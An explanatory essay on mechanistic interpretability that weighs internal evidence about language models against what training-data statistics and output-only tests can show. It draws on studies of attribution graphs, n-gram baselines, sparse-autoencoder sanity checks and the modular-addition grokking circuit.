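# What findings about a model's mechanism show that its training data and its outputs do not

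## What it means to say how a model computes

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants, called weights, are set by an automatic training process rather than by a person. An engineer can therefore have a complete copy of a network and run it without knowing how it reaches its answers. Developers design the training process but almost never understand the mechanisms the network learns, which is the starting point of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). A mechanism finding is a claim about the steps a network takes to reach its answers. For example, "the model adds by looking up the last digits in a table" is a mechanism finding, whether or not it is true, while "the model adds correctly" only describes the model's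 outputs.

Some critics suspect that interpretability tools mostly return what a reader of the training data could have guessed. Lucius Bushnaq illustrated this worry with a thought experiment in the top-voted comment on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a debate about the field's prospects on the forum LessWrong. In his example, a network draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers turn the request into fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and length of tail, and the next thirty draw a picture from those numbers using only geometry. A sparse autoencoder is a tool that rewrites a network's internal numbers as a sum of a few ingredients from a large dictionary. Bushnaq guesses that, applied to the drawing half, it would find "giraffe" and "elephant", and with a bigger dictionary "fat giraffe". But the drawing half has no giraffe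 variable. If someone set the fifty numbers by hand to suit a unicorn, the network would draw one, even if its training data contained no unicorns. The tool would have picked up which animals people ask for and missed the procedure the network uses to draw them.

Casper (2024) argued in *EIS XIII* that an Anthropic paper on sparse autoencoders offered "streetlight demos" and cherry-picked examples, and did not compare its method with simpler ones. In the 2023 dialogue, Ryan Greenblatt wanted researchers who took on the projects proposed there to try other methods seriously and compare the results. As a test, he asked, "could we have learned these facts by just playing with the model?"

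Defenders answer with findings about computation, mainly those of Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025). *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from Anthropic, and reports, among other findings, that the model often settles on a rhyme word before it writes the line. In the dialogue, Neel Nanda had listed "Do models plan?" among the more speculative projects, and Buck Shlegeris had said that success on any of the listed projects, by his definition, would shock him. The 2025 work probably does not meet that definition, since he wanted explanations that account for nearly all of a behaviour, and Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

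Part of this quarrel is about usefulness. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes his team's move from ambitious reverse engineering to work that it can judge on testable tasks. But a finding can be true and new without being useful, so usefulness is best kept separate from whether the data or the outputs would have revealed the same thing.

### Inside a language model

A transformer, the design behind today's language models, takes in text as tokens, which are words, word fragments and special characters. Lindsey and colleagues introduce their method with the unfinished prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". For each token's position in the text, the model keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. At first, this list encodes little more than the token at that position.

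The list then passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so the list at "is" can hold information about "Dallas". The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works within one position, passing its numbers through simple units called neurons. Both parts add their results to the residual stream, where later layers can use them. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A token's probability is proportional to *e* raised to its logit, so a token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely. The model outputs a token, appends it to the row of tokens and starts again.

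Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt. They change with the prompt, while the weights stay the same. Internal evidence comes from examining the weights or activations, or from altering them and observing what happens. An output-only experiment varies only the prompt and records only the text or the output probabilities.

"Austin" is the right answer, and the model could reach it in at least two ways. It could go from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised the ending of a similar sentence in training.

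### The instruments

Single neurons are poor evidence because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features instead. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that is active for one recognisable property of the input or of the upcoming output. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* uses an imaginary network of three neurons to explain the simplest way to find one. A researcher runs the network on various texts about cats and averages the activations, getting, say, [0.8, 0, 0.35]. This average marks a direction, and the researcher can measure how closely any new set of activations points the same way. That measurement serves as a simple probe, which is a classifier that detects a property from the activations. A probe that works shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it.

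A probe also finds only what someone thought to look for. A transcoder is less limited in this way. It is an auxiliary network trained to reproduce the output of the model's MLP layers using features that are mostly inactive and, ideally, readable. Lindsey and colleagues trained one with 30 million features and substituted it for the MLPs, which gave them a "replacement model" easier to read than the original. From this they compute an attribution graph, which shows how features influenced one another and the output on one prompt. But differences between the replacement model's activations and the original's go into "error nodes" that nobody can interpret, and the graph doesn't explain the attention patterns, which are taken from the original model. The researchers also prune the graph and sort its features by hand into groups with names like "Texas" and "say a capital".

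For the Dallas prompt, the graph showed one path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin", and another from "capital" through "say a capital" to "say Austin". It also showed a shortcut. Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis and test it in the original model by intervention, which means changing an activation during a run and observing what else changes. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model finish the sentence with something other than a capital.

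The swap is the stronger test. Lindsey and colleagues took the "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, activated them in the Dallas prompt and suppressed the "Texas" features. The model answered "Sacramento", even though the prompt still contained the word "Dallas". If the model had only memorised a link from the Dallas sentence to "Austin", there would be no reason to expect that answer. Swaps needed a stronger intervention when the substitute was not a US state. Lindsey and colleagues also warn that some of the agreement between graph and intervention follows automatically from how they hold activations fixed, so they give most weight to changes in the model's output. They call their cases existence proofs and acknowledge that the selection is biased towards what their tools can detect.

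### Three strengths of dataset inspection

Dataset inspection means learning about a model by analysing its training or evaluation data, without looking inside the model. Someone who says "you could have got that from the data" may mean any of three activities, which differ a good deal in how much they can reveal.

Reading and counting text in the training data gives the weakest evidence. An analyst can count how often "Dallas" occurs near "Texas", or search for the exact sentence about the capital. If the sentence never occurs, the model cannot have memorised it word for word. If it occurs ten thousand times, memorisation is a good guess, though a model that has memorised the sentence may also be able to work out the answer in steps.

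A stronger method is to read the examples on which a feature is active. Lindsey and colleagues label their features this way, using passages from open datasets. The reader looks only at text, but the model's activations selected that text, so the method already involves looking inside the model. The label is a reader's summary of some texts, and it can mislead. Shlegeris pointed out that a so-called French neuron, which is active on French text, may be doing something inexplicable that happens only when the text is French.

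Sam Marks, replying to Bushnaq under ryan_greenblatt and colleagues' dialogue, described a partial check, which is to run the same tool on a network whose weights have been scrambled so that nothing it learned remains. Any sensible-looking feature must then come from the data. He and two collaborators tried this on Pythia-70m, a small open language model. Most features from the scrambled network were active on more than a tenth of all tokens, with no visible pattern, and the best of them only detected a single token such as "man". The features from the trained network looked much better, so the tool does respond to something that training put there. However, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports in its title that the automatic scores researchers use to grade features fail to make this distinction. A reader in *Can somebody ELI5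 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum thread about a result of this kind, blamed the scoring and bet that a person looking at the features would still see the difference.

The strongest form of inspection is to derive what a given kind of learner would do with the data. Marks gives a loose example. A model that must predict the next token gains from noticing any correlation that helps, so most of the clusters in its activations should match concepts it has really learned. A sharper example is that a network with room for only a thousand numbers cannot store a million unrelated answers, so if it gets them all right, the answers must follow some rule that the network exploits. Such arguments let us infer something about a model's internals without examining them, but they require knowing the architecture, the training objective and often the details of the training procedure,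 as well as the data. Nobody can yet carry them very far for a large language model. A critic who relies on this form of inspection should produce the derivation, preferably one that does not depend on already knowing the answer.

### Two programs that double a number

Even if we could derive a model's mechanism perfectly from its training data, a finding about that mechanism would still be a claim about the model, and the data would be evidence for it.

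One program doubles whole numbers from 0 to 99 by looking up the answer in a table of a hundred entries (0 gives 0, 1 gives 2, and so on up to 99 gives 198). Another program copies the number and adds the copy to the original. Both fit the same hundred training pairs and give the same answers, so even a complete description of those pairs would not show whether a program looks up the answer or adds the number to itself.

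Data and outputs can still tell us something about mechanism. When asked to double 100, the adder returns 200, while the table has no entry. Or suppose that the training data held only sixty of the pairs and the program gets the other forty right. Inspecting the dataset and testing the outputs would then together rule out a bare table of the training pairs as the mechanism.

However, they have not shown that the program is the adder. A third program could write the number in binary and shift the digits one place to the left, so that 111 (seven) becomes 1110 (fourteen). Shifting doubles every whole number, so no list of answers can distinguish this program from the adder. Looking inside the programs does distinguish them. Given 7, the adder holds two copies, and overwriting one copy with 3 changes the answer to 10, while the shifter has no second copy to overwrite.

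LawrenceC (2026) argues in *Or, partly against discussion about generic "features" in mechanistic interpretability* that a reconstructed program which matches the original on every possible input is, in a meaningful sense, successful reverse engineering. He adds that a network may have no single clean algorithm, and that a description by individual inputs, by groups of similar inputs or by underlying variables can each be right for some purpose. This is hard to fault for a network with a hundred possible inputs. But a language model has far more inputs than anyone can test, and a lookup table and a program that adds can agree on the tested inputs but differ on the rest. LawrenceC acknowledges that a description in terms of features the network does not use will probably generalise differently from the network.

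Data also contain patterns that a model never uses. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives the example of a model that receives two numbers, *x* and *y*, which in the data always fall on one complicated curve. Although the model treats the numbers as unrelated, its activations will trace the curve because they are transformed inputs, and an analyst may well conclude that the model has learned the curve. One commenter replied that an intervention would expose this mistake, because changing an unused pattern should not change the output as predicted. This test helps, but another commenter pointed out that a direction merely close to the one the model uses might also pass it.

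### Four questions for any mechanism finding

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford blog post, recommends assessing claims one by one instead of dismissing the whole area. Four questions, asked in this order, are enough to assess a claim. The Dallas case illustrates each one.

1. What exactly is claimed? Here, that on this prompt a representation of Texas helps to cause the answer "Austin". The claim does not extend to all questions with two steps, and it allows for a shortcut running alongside.

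2. What does the data already predict? Any large collection of English text links Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin, so the right answer is no surprise. Earlier studies had found signs of reasoning in several steps in other models, so a two-step route was a reasonable bet too. It was still a bet: the same text would also support a memorised shortcut.

3. Is the internal evidence causal? A label or a successful probe would not be. The swap to "Sacramento" is. Causal tests need controls as well, since *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, warns that even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

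4. What would the best output-only experiment show, and what would it leave open? A fair comparison takes the cleverest experiment available. One could ask about hundreds of small towns whose sentences appear nowhere in the training data, or stipulate in the prompt that Dallas now belongs to California and see whether "Sacramento" comes back. Success would be good evidence that the model can combine two facts. It would leave open whether the model does so on the original prompt, where a shortcut is also available.

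## What the training data explains, and when an internal finding only repeats it

A language model's training data predicts a good deal of its behaviour, and several groups have measured how much. Their results are a baseline for findings about mechanism. If word counts already predict what a model will do, an internal finding has to provide information that the counts don't.

### Predicting the next word by counting

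The simplest predictions use n-grams, which are runs of *n* words or tokens. An n-gram rule looks up the last few words in the training text and predicts from what came next. If "the tired dog" occurs a hundred times and "slept" follows it forty times, the rule gives "slept" a probability of 40%. Long runs are often missing from the training text, so a practical rule backs off by trying the last seven tokens, then the last six, until it finds a match. The infini-gram model, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes, has no upper limit on *n* and uses the longest match in the corpus.

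Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, tested how often such rules agree with a transformer that had 160 million weights and was trained on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories generated by GPT-4. Nguyen allowed more flexible rules than plain back-off. Each rule keeps some of the last seven tokens, ignores others and replaces others with a wildcard, so one rule for "the tired dog" counts what follows "the", any word, and "dog". For every token in 100 stories outside the training set, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities came closest to the transformer's. That rule's top choice matched the transformer's 78% of the time. In one story Roxy "loved to climb", but after "loved to" both the transformer and the best rule put "play" first. On Wikipedia the agreement was 68%.

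These figures overstate how well the rules predict the transformer's output, because Nguyen chose each rule after seeing that output and had hundreds to choose from. Plain back-off over the same seven tokens is a fairer measure of what the data predicts, since it leaves no such choice, and it agreed with the transformer only 56.7% of the time. Just letting the analyst decide afterwards how many of the last tokens to count raises that to 65.6%. Nguyen acknowledges this and calls the rules descriptions, not explanations, because we can't tell in advance which rule the transformer will match.

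Nguyen trained five copies of the model that differed only in the order of the training data. Where the five agreed closely on the next token, some n-gram rule usually fitted their predictions well, even if the preceding words were rare in training. So agreement between copies is a sign that a simple rule exists, though it doesn't identify the rule.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, removed the choice by fitting one formula to all words at once. The formula predicts the logarithm of a word's probability from how common the word is, how often it follows the previous four words, and how close its meaning is to that of the preceding words. They fitted it separately to each of 1,418 snapshots, taken at different stages of training from models with up to 12 billion parameters, using about 78,000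 words in sentences that appear in none of the models' training data. At best, the formula accounted for 98% of the variance.

That 98% comes from early in training. The fit peaks when word frequency has its strongest effect on the predictions, at between 86% and 98% depending on the model, and then drops sharply. It stays above half even for the largest models, but it drops furthest for them, as they begin to beat smaller models on standard benchmarks. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) reports a similar trend in the Pythia family of open models. The rank correlation between the models' probabilities and 5-gram scores from Wikipedia was 0.57 for the 70-million-parameter model and 0.44 for the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

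Michaelov and colleagues found that it hardly mattered whether the n-gram counts came from the model's own training corpus or from a different one. The formula mostly captures regularities of English that any large corpus shares, so a sceptic can often make a data-based prediction about a commercial model even when its training data is secret.

Even a perfect fit would not settle what the mechanism is, just as it did not for the programs that double a number. In *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025), which Michaelov and colleagues cite, Chang and Bergen looked inside Pythia models and found small circuits that predict a word from the one before it. The correlations make those circuits unsurprising, but could not alone establish that they exist. By contrast, Nguyen's example of a task beyond n-gram rules is a request for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics.

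### Common numbers and common facts

Counts from the training data can also predict where a model will go wrong. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, two solved examples and then a question such as "What is 24 times 18?" They had counted how often each number occurs in the Pile, the public text collection on which GPT-J was trained. Accuracy in multiplication was 77.6 percentage points higher when the first number was among the most common 10% than when it was among the least common 10%. For addition problems, which GPT-J got right 88% of the time overall, the gap was 16.8 points. Even the least common numbers occurred millions of times.

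Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model which had learned to multiply would do about as well with 23 as with 24. GPT-J's accuracy on the two differed by more than 20 points. This is good evidence that GPT-J had not mastered multiplication, but weak evidence about how it multiplied when it was right. It could do worse on rare numbers because it had memorised fewer of their products, or because it used a genuine procedure but represented those numbers poorly. Common numbers also tend to be small or round, which makes their products easier to compute by almost any method.

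GPT-J is an old model. A more recent line of work asks whether word counts can predict what is inside a model, which is a more direct challenge to the interpretability researcher. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied facts such as which instrument a musician plays. When a model reads "Miles Davis plays the", a middle layer holds a list of numbers *s* for Miles Davis, and the last layer holds a list *o* from which the model produces "trumpet". Many nonlinear steps lie between the two. Earlier researchers had nevertheless found that for some relations a single linear formula,

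*o* ≈ *Ws* + *b*,

works for nearly every subject. Here *W* is a table of multipliers and *b* a fixed list of numbers, and the same *W* and *b* serve for Miles Davis and for Cat Stevens. Merullo and colleagues estimated them from eight examples per relation, by measuring how small changes in *s* alter *o*. To test the result causally, they edited the representation of Miles Davis so that the model should answer "guitar", and recorded how often edits of this kind worked. They call that share the relation's causality score.

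They then searched about two trillion tokens of the training data for OLMo, a family of models whose data is public, and counted how often the two halves of each fact occurred together. The counts correlated with the causality scores at 0.82. In the OLMo model with seven billion parameters, scores averaged above 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had occurred together about 1,000 times on average. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J and about 4,000 for the OLMo model with one billion parameters. It made no difference whether a model reached the threshold early or late in training.

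So a count of words can predict whether a model has a particular internal structure. This is probably the best case for the view that the data already contains what interpretability researchers find. But researchers had to discover the linear formula by examining activations before anyone could ask which relations would have it. Merullo and colleagues also did not retrain a model with altered frequencies, so the link with frequency is still a correlation.

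Stars and their constellations are an exception. They occur together only about 21 times on average, and the linear formula works badly for them, with a causality score of 44%. Yet the larger OLMo model names the right constellation 84% of the time when the prompt includes a few examples. The training data correctly predicts that the linear mechanism will be weak, but it doesn't show which mechanism produces the correct answers. Merullo and colleagues leave that question open.

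They also used measurements from inside the model to estimate what was in its training data. A statistical model given how well the linear formula worked for a fact could estimate how often the fact's second half ("The Beatles", say) occurred in training, to within a factor of ten, about 70% of the time. One given only the probability and accuracy of the language model's answers did about 30 points worse. When they fitted the method on OLMo and applied it to GPT-J, the estimates were this close 65% of the time using internal measurements, 42% using outputs, and 31% when always guessing the average. When they fitted it on GPT-J and applied it to OLMo, the advantage was much smaller, at 49% against 41% for outputs.

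Individual estimates could be far off. The method used the fact that Arcturus belongs to Boötes to estimate that "Boötes" appeared almost a million times, but the true count was 2,817. Still, on average the activations carried information about the data that these output measures lacked. Better prompts might have narrowed the difference.

### Tracing an answer to its documents

These studies all work with totals, but one can also ask which documents a single answer came from. OLMoTrace, a search tool covered in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, finds stretches of a model's output that occur word for word in the training text. It keeps only stretches that aren't part of a longer match and don't cut words in half. This is dataset inspection in the strict sense, since it requires only the output and the corpus. But a match does not show that the model relied on the matching document. Stock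 phrases match thousands of documents, most of which probably made no difference to the answer.

Influence functions aim at that difference. They estimate how an answer's probability would change if a given document had counted for slightly more in training. The direct way to find out would be to retrain the model for every document, which nobody can afford. The estimate uses this formula instead:

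influence of document *x* = −∇*f*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*x*)

*L*(*x*) is the model's error on the document, and ∇*L*(*x*) lists how that error changes with each weight. ∇*f* does the same for *f*, which measures how probable the answer is. *H* describes how the training error curves as the weights change together, and its inverse is used to estimate how the weights would change if training gave the document more emphasis. All these quantities depend on the trained weights, so influence functions already use the model's internals.

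Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied the method to two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They gave each model 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line through two points, and ranked five million training documents by their influence on each answer. If the models look up stored answers, the most influential documents should contain those answers. The answer appeared in the top 500 documents for 55% of factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero.

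For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, Ruis and colleagues did find documents in the sample that contained the answer to a reasoning step, but these documents ranked outside the top 500. The high-ranking documents tended to show a method. On slope questions, documents with code or a formula for computing a slope appeared in the top 100 for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. A document that strongly influenced one slope question usually influenced the others too, even though the questions used different numbers.

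This makes simple retrieval of stored answers unlikely for these questions. But the five million documents are a small sample of the training data, and a rare but decisive document could lie outside it. Ruis and colleagues think this is implausible for arithmetic on small numbers. The calculation also treats attention as fixed and ignores the later training that taught the models to follow instructions. One test supports the method. When they retrained a model without the documents that the method ranked highest, accuracy fell more than when they removed documents at random, though this test used fine-tuning data, the smaller body of text for later training.

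If the conclusion is right, and the model learned from documents that show how to compute slopes, we know where the skill came from but not the steps the model uses. A reader can learn from a textbook formula to subtract one coordinate from another, but not how a transformer does the subtraction.

### Labels that come from the text

So far we have treated the data as an alternative to internal evidence. The critic also worries that supposedly internal evidence may itself be about the data, which is a real possibility given how features are usually labelled.

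A sparse autoencoder can produce tens of thousands of features, too many for people to describe by hand. Researchers therefore run the model over a large body of text and collect the passages on which each feature is most active. A language model reads these passages and writes a description, such as "legal terms". To score the description, researchers give it to a language model along with new passages in which some tokens are marked. That model must pick out the passages where the feature is active on the marked tokens. A good score means the description predicts when the feature is active.

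This procedure doesn't test what the network does with the feature. If a network turned each occurrence of "giraffe" into roughly the same pattern of numbers and never used it, the label could still be "giraffes" and the score could still be excellent. Reading the examples can still reveal something unexpected, as when Lindsey and colleagues found an addition feature that is active on citations. But the examples are passages of text, and the pattern readers see in them may be only a pattern in the text.

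A network with random weights provides a clean test. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of them. In one version they replaced every weight with random noise with the same average and spread as the original weights. In another they kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each token at the input, and randomised the rest. They also used Pythia's weights from before training.

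A control used the trained model but gave each token a fresh random embedding every time it occurred. Features from this control scored near chance. In the largest model, features from the randomised versions scored about as well as those from the trained one.

Earlier checks were more favourable to the tool. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), for instance, Bricken and colleagues found that such scores clearly separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones. This is consistent with the results of Heap and colleagues, who also found relatively low scores for randomised versions of the smaller models, with the gap between trained and randomised models narrowing as the models grew.

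Heap and colleagues suggest that an untrained network can have readable features because text already has the structure that the autoencoder looks for. Suppose that an input is a sum of a few ingredients from a long list. We can write it as *Dz*, where the columns of *D* are the ingredients and *z* gives the amount of each. Multiplying by any matrix *W*, even a random one, gives *WDz*. This changes the directions of the ingredients but not their amounts, so an autoencoder can in principle still pick out the ingredients. Heap and colleagues also ran small simulations, which suggest that a random network may sharpen this structure, but they leave open which effect matters more in a transformer.

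Trained and random networks differed in a way that the scores did not capture. In random networks, a typical feature was active on one token or a handful. In trained networks, features were active on more and more different tokens in later layers, as one would expect if these layers represent something more abstract than single words. Heap and colleagues conclude that the scores are insufficient evidence of learned computation, but they explicitly do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

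### Random dictionaries

Another test also keeps the network trained but makes the autoencoder partly random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, after a simpler experiment on artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features and made each artificial activation by adding up about 20 of them. As in real text, some features were common and most were rare. They then trained four well-known types of sparse autoencoder, each with exactly 3,200 dictionary entries and the correct setting for how many should be active at once.

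All four reproduced the activations fairly well, explaining about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the features they recovered were among the most common. Real activations may be harder or easier than these, and the experiment made features occur independently, which they don't in real text. But it shows that a dictionary can reconstruct activations well even when most of its features are wrong.

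Nobody knows the true features of real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with restricted ones, mainly on Google's open model Gemma-2-2B. An autoencoder has an encoder, which decides when each feature is active, and a decoder, which gives each feature its direction. They froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values. In a milder "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions could move a little from their random starting values. The restricted autoencoders scored close to the ordinary ones on several standard tests, with 0.87 against 0.90 for readable descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a named concept with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing.

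The causal result matters most here because intervention is supposed to separate a real finding from a plausible label. In the editing test, researchers take a sentence about Paris, replace some of its feature values with those for Tokyo, and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. If near-random features pass this test, passing is weak evidence that the features are the model's own.

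But the soft-frozen directions were only partly random, because training could move them as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). A direction can meet that condition and still have a similarity of 0.6 with another direction at right angles to its starting point. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's activations, almost any direction is nearly at right angles to a random one, so the soft-frozen decoder had plenty of room to learn. Learning the features does help, though less than one would hope. Fully frozen decoders had an editing score of 0.57 to 0.62, against 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary autoencoders. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features had description scores above 0.7.

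The editing test also uses training to select features that produce the desired change. With more than 70,000 features to select from, some combination of random ones may well produce it. In the Dallas experiment, Lindsey and colleagues instead took the "Texas" and "California" features from their graphs, without searching for features that would yield "Sacramento". They also used a transcoder. Korznikov and colleagues did not test transcoders and do not claim that their numbers apply to them.

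### Finding what nobody thought to look for

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders help with practical tasks. The autoencoders at first looked promising for spotting spurious correlations and poor-quality data, but simple baselines gave similar results. Both tasks concern the data, so it is not very surprising that they don't require a dictionary of the model's features. But the baselines included ordinary probes, which also read activations, so the result counts against sparse autoencoders more than against looking inside models.

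Peng and colleagues reply, in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025), that such comparisons test the wrong use. Someone who already has a concept in mind can collect examples and train a probe. A sparse autoencoder works without a list of concepts and can find one nobody had thought of, so a poor result on known concepts doesn't show that it is poor at finding new ones.

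This is a fair point, and it fits the history of the linear formula for facts, which someone had to find before anyone could predict it. How much it helps depends on what one wants to discover. A social scientist who wants to know how two collections of letters differ can use a feature that only reflects the text, because the text is what they are studying. Someone studying a model's mechanism can treat the same feature only as a suggestion about where to look. The artificial-data experiment is also a reason for caution, because the autoencoders mostly recovered common features, and many of the concepts nobody has thought of are presumably rare.

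### Two checks

A reader can first check a new internal finding against a baseline that has no access to what the model learned. For a claim about which word comes next, the baseline is an n-gram rule fixed before anyone looks at the model's output. For a claim about features, it is the same tool applied to a network with random weights, and preferably also a partly random dictionary applied to the trained network. A high description score is not enough if the random version gets it too. The evidence is stronger if the feature does something its random counterparts don't, such as staying active across many wordings of one idea.

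The other check is to intervene on the model. Researchers should first predict which output will change and which will stay the same, then repeat the intervention with random features of similar strength. If they searched for features that produce the desired change, they should search the random features in the same way. An intervention can also confirm what the data already suggested, as it might for the word-pair circuits in Pythia. Such a finding would be less surprising, but it would still tell us how the model works.

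## How a small transformer learned modular addition with sines and cosines

A network that only adds two numbers below 113 has 12,769 possible inputs, few enough for researchers to check a proposed mechanism on all of them, which they can't do for a language model. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) ran this check on a small transformer in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* and found that it adds by rotating numbers around a circle. In a later review attached to his post *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda wrote that the work was valuable mainly for proving that this kind of reverse engineering is possible, and that people tend to overrate the algorithm itself.

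### A table with gaps

The network's task is modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The result of *a* + *b* mod *p* is the remainder when we divide *a* + *b* by *p*. With *p* = 113, adding 100 and 50 gives 37.

Nanda and colleagues trained the network on a random 30% of the 12,769 entries in the addition table and tested it on the rest. Each input has three tokens (*a*, *b* and an equals sign), and the network gives its answer at the equals sign. Every number is a separate token, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), which introduced tasks of this kind, compares them to filling in a Sudoku. It points out that a network can't distinguish addition mod 96 from multiplication of the non-zero numbers mod 97, because the two tables are the same once we rename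 the symbols.

The transformer has a single layer, with four attention heads that work in parallel and an MLP of 512 neurons. Training lowers the loss, which is the average negative log probability that the network assigns to the right answer. It also shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, which is called weight decay.

Power and colleagues had trained a similar network on half of the table for division mod 97. It was nearly perfect on that half within a thousand steps, but took almost a million steps to do as well on the other half. They named this late jump from memorising to generalising "grokking". The network that Nanda and colleagues studied also soon reached 100% on its training pairs, but did badly on the others until about 10,000 passes through the data (epochs), when it rose to nearly 100% on those too. All five of their runs from different random starting points showed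 the jump.

By the end of training, the network could fill in almost 9,000 sums it had never seen. As with the doubling programs, this shows that the network wasn't just looking up training pairs in a table, but it doesn't identify the procedure the network used.

### Adding by rotation

Suppose that we space the numbers 0 to *p* − 1 evenly around a circle, so that the number *a* sits at the angle *wa*, where

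*w* = 2π*k*/*p*.

The whole number *k* is the frequency. With *k* = 1, counting up from 0 to *p* takes us round the circle once. With *k* = 2, each step is twice as long, so we go round twice. For *p* = 113 there are 56 different frequencies, because *k* and 113 − *k* take the same steps round the circle in opposite directions.

The embedding supplies the position of each number on the circle: cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*) for *a*, and cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*) for *b*. The attention heads and the MLP then combine these using the school identities for adding angles:

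cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

The network never has to work out a remainder, since an angle that passes a full turn is the same as the angle without that turn. Finally, it scores each candidate answer *c* by rotating back by *c*:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*))sin(*wc*)

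For each candidate *c*, cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are fixed numbers, so the network can store them in its output weights. The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when *c* equals *a* + *b* mod *p*. The network computes this score at several frequencies and adds the results. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this algorithm the Clock to distinguish it from another that some networks learn for the same task.

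If *p* = 7, *a* = 5 and *b* = 4, the right answer is 2. With *k* = 1, 5 has cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97, and 4 has cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43. The identities give a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of 0.97 for the sum, which is the position of 2 on the circle. The scores of all seven candidates are as follows.

| Candidate *c* | Score with *k* = 1 | Score with *k* = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
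| 1 and 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 and 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 and 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the right answer, 2, scores only 0.38 higher than its neighbours. If these scores were the logits, the network would give 2 about one and a half times the probability of 3. Adding the second frequency increases the gap to 1.60, which would make 2 about five times as likely as the next-highest-scoring answer.

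With 113 numbers, a single frequency does much worse. Whichever one we choose, two wrong answers sit right next to the correct one on the circle and score 0.998. For *k* = 14, these are the answers off by 8, because 14 × 8 is 112, one short of a full 113. But the same two answers score −0.99 at *k* = 35. Answers off by 16 score 0.96 at *k* = 35 but well below zero at *k* = 52. The right answer is the only one at which all the waves peak.

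In exact arithmetic, one frequency would be enough to give the right answer the highest score. But to assign that answer a high probability, the network would need very large output weights, which weight decay discourages. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, tested this on related networks by removing all but a few frequencies. With one frequency left the network could not add, with two its loss was still high, and with three its loss was close to zero.

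How a network multiplies cos(*wa*) by cos(*wb*) is less obvious, since most of its operations are weighted sums. An attention head can do this because it calculates how much weight to give *a* and *b*, then multiplies those weights by the information it copies from each. In two of the four heads, both the weights and the copied information were waves of mainly one frequency, so their product contained the terms in the identities. The other two heads mainly made the waves larger.

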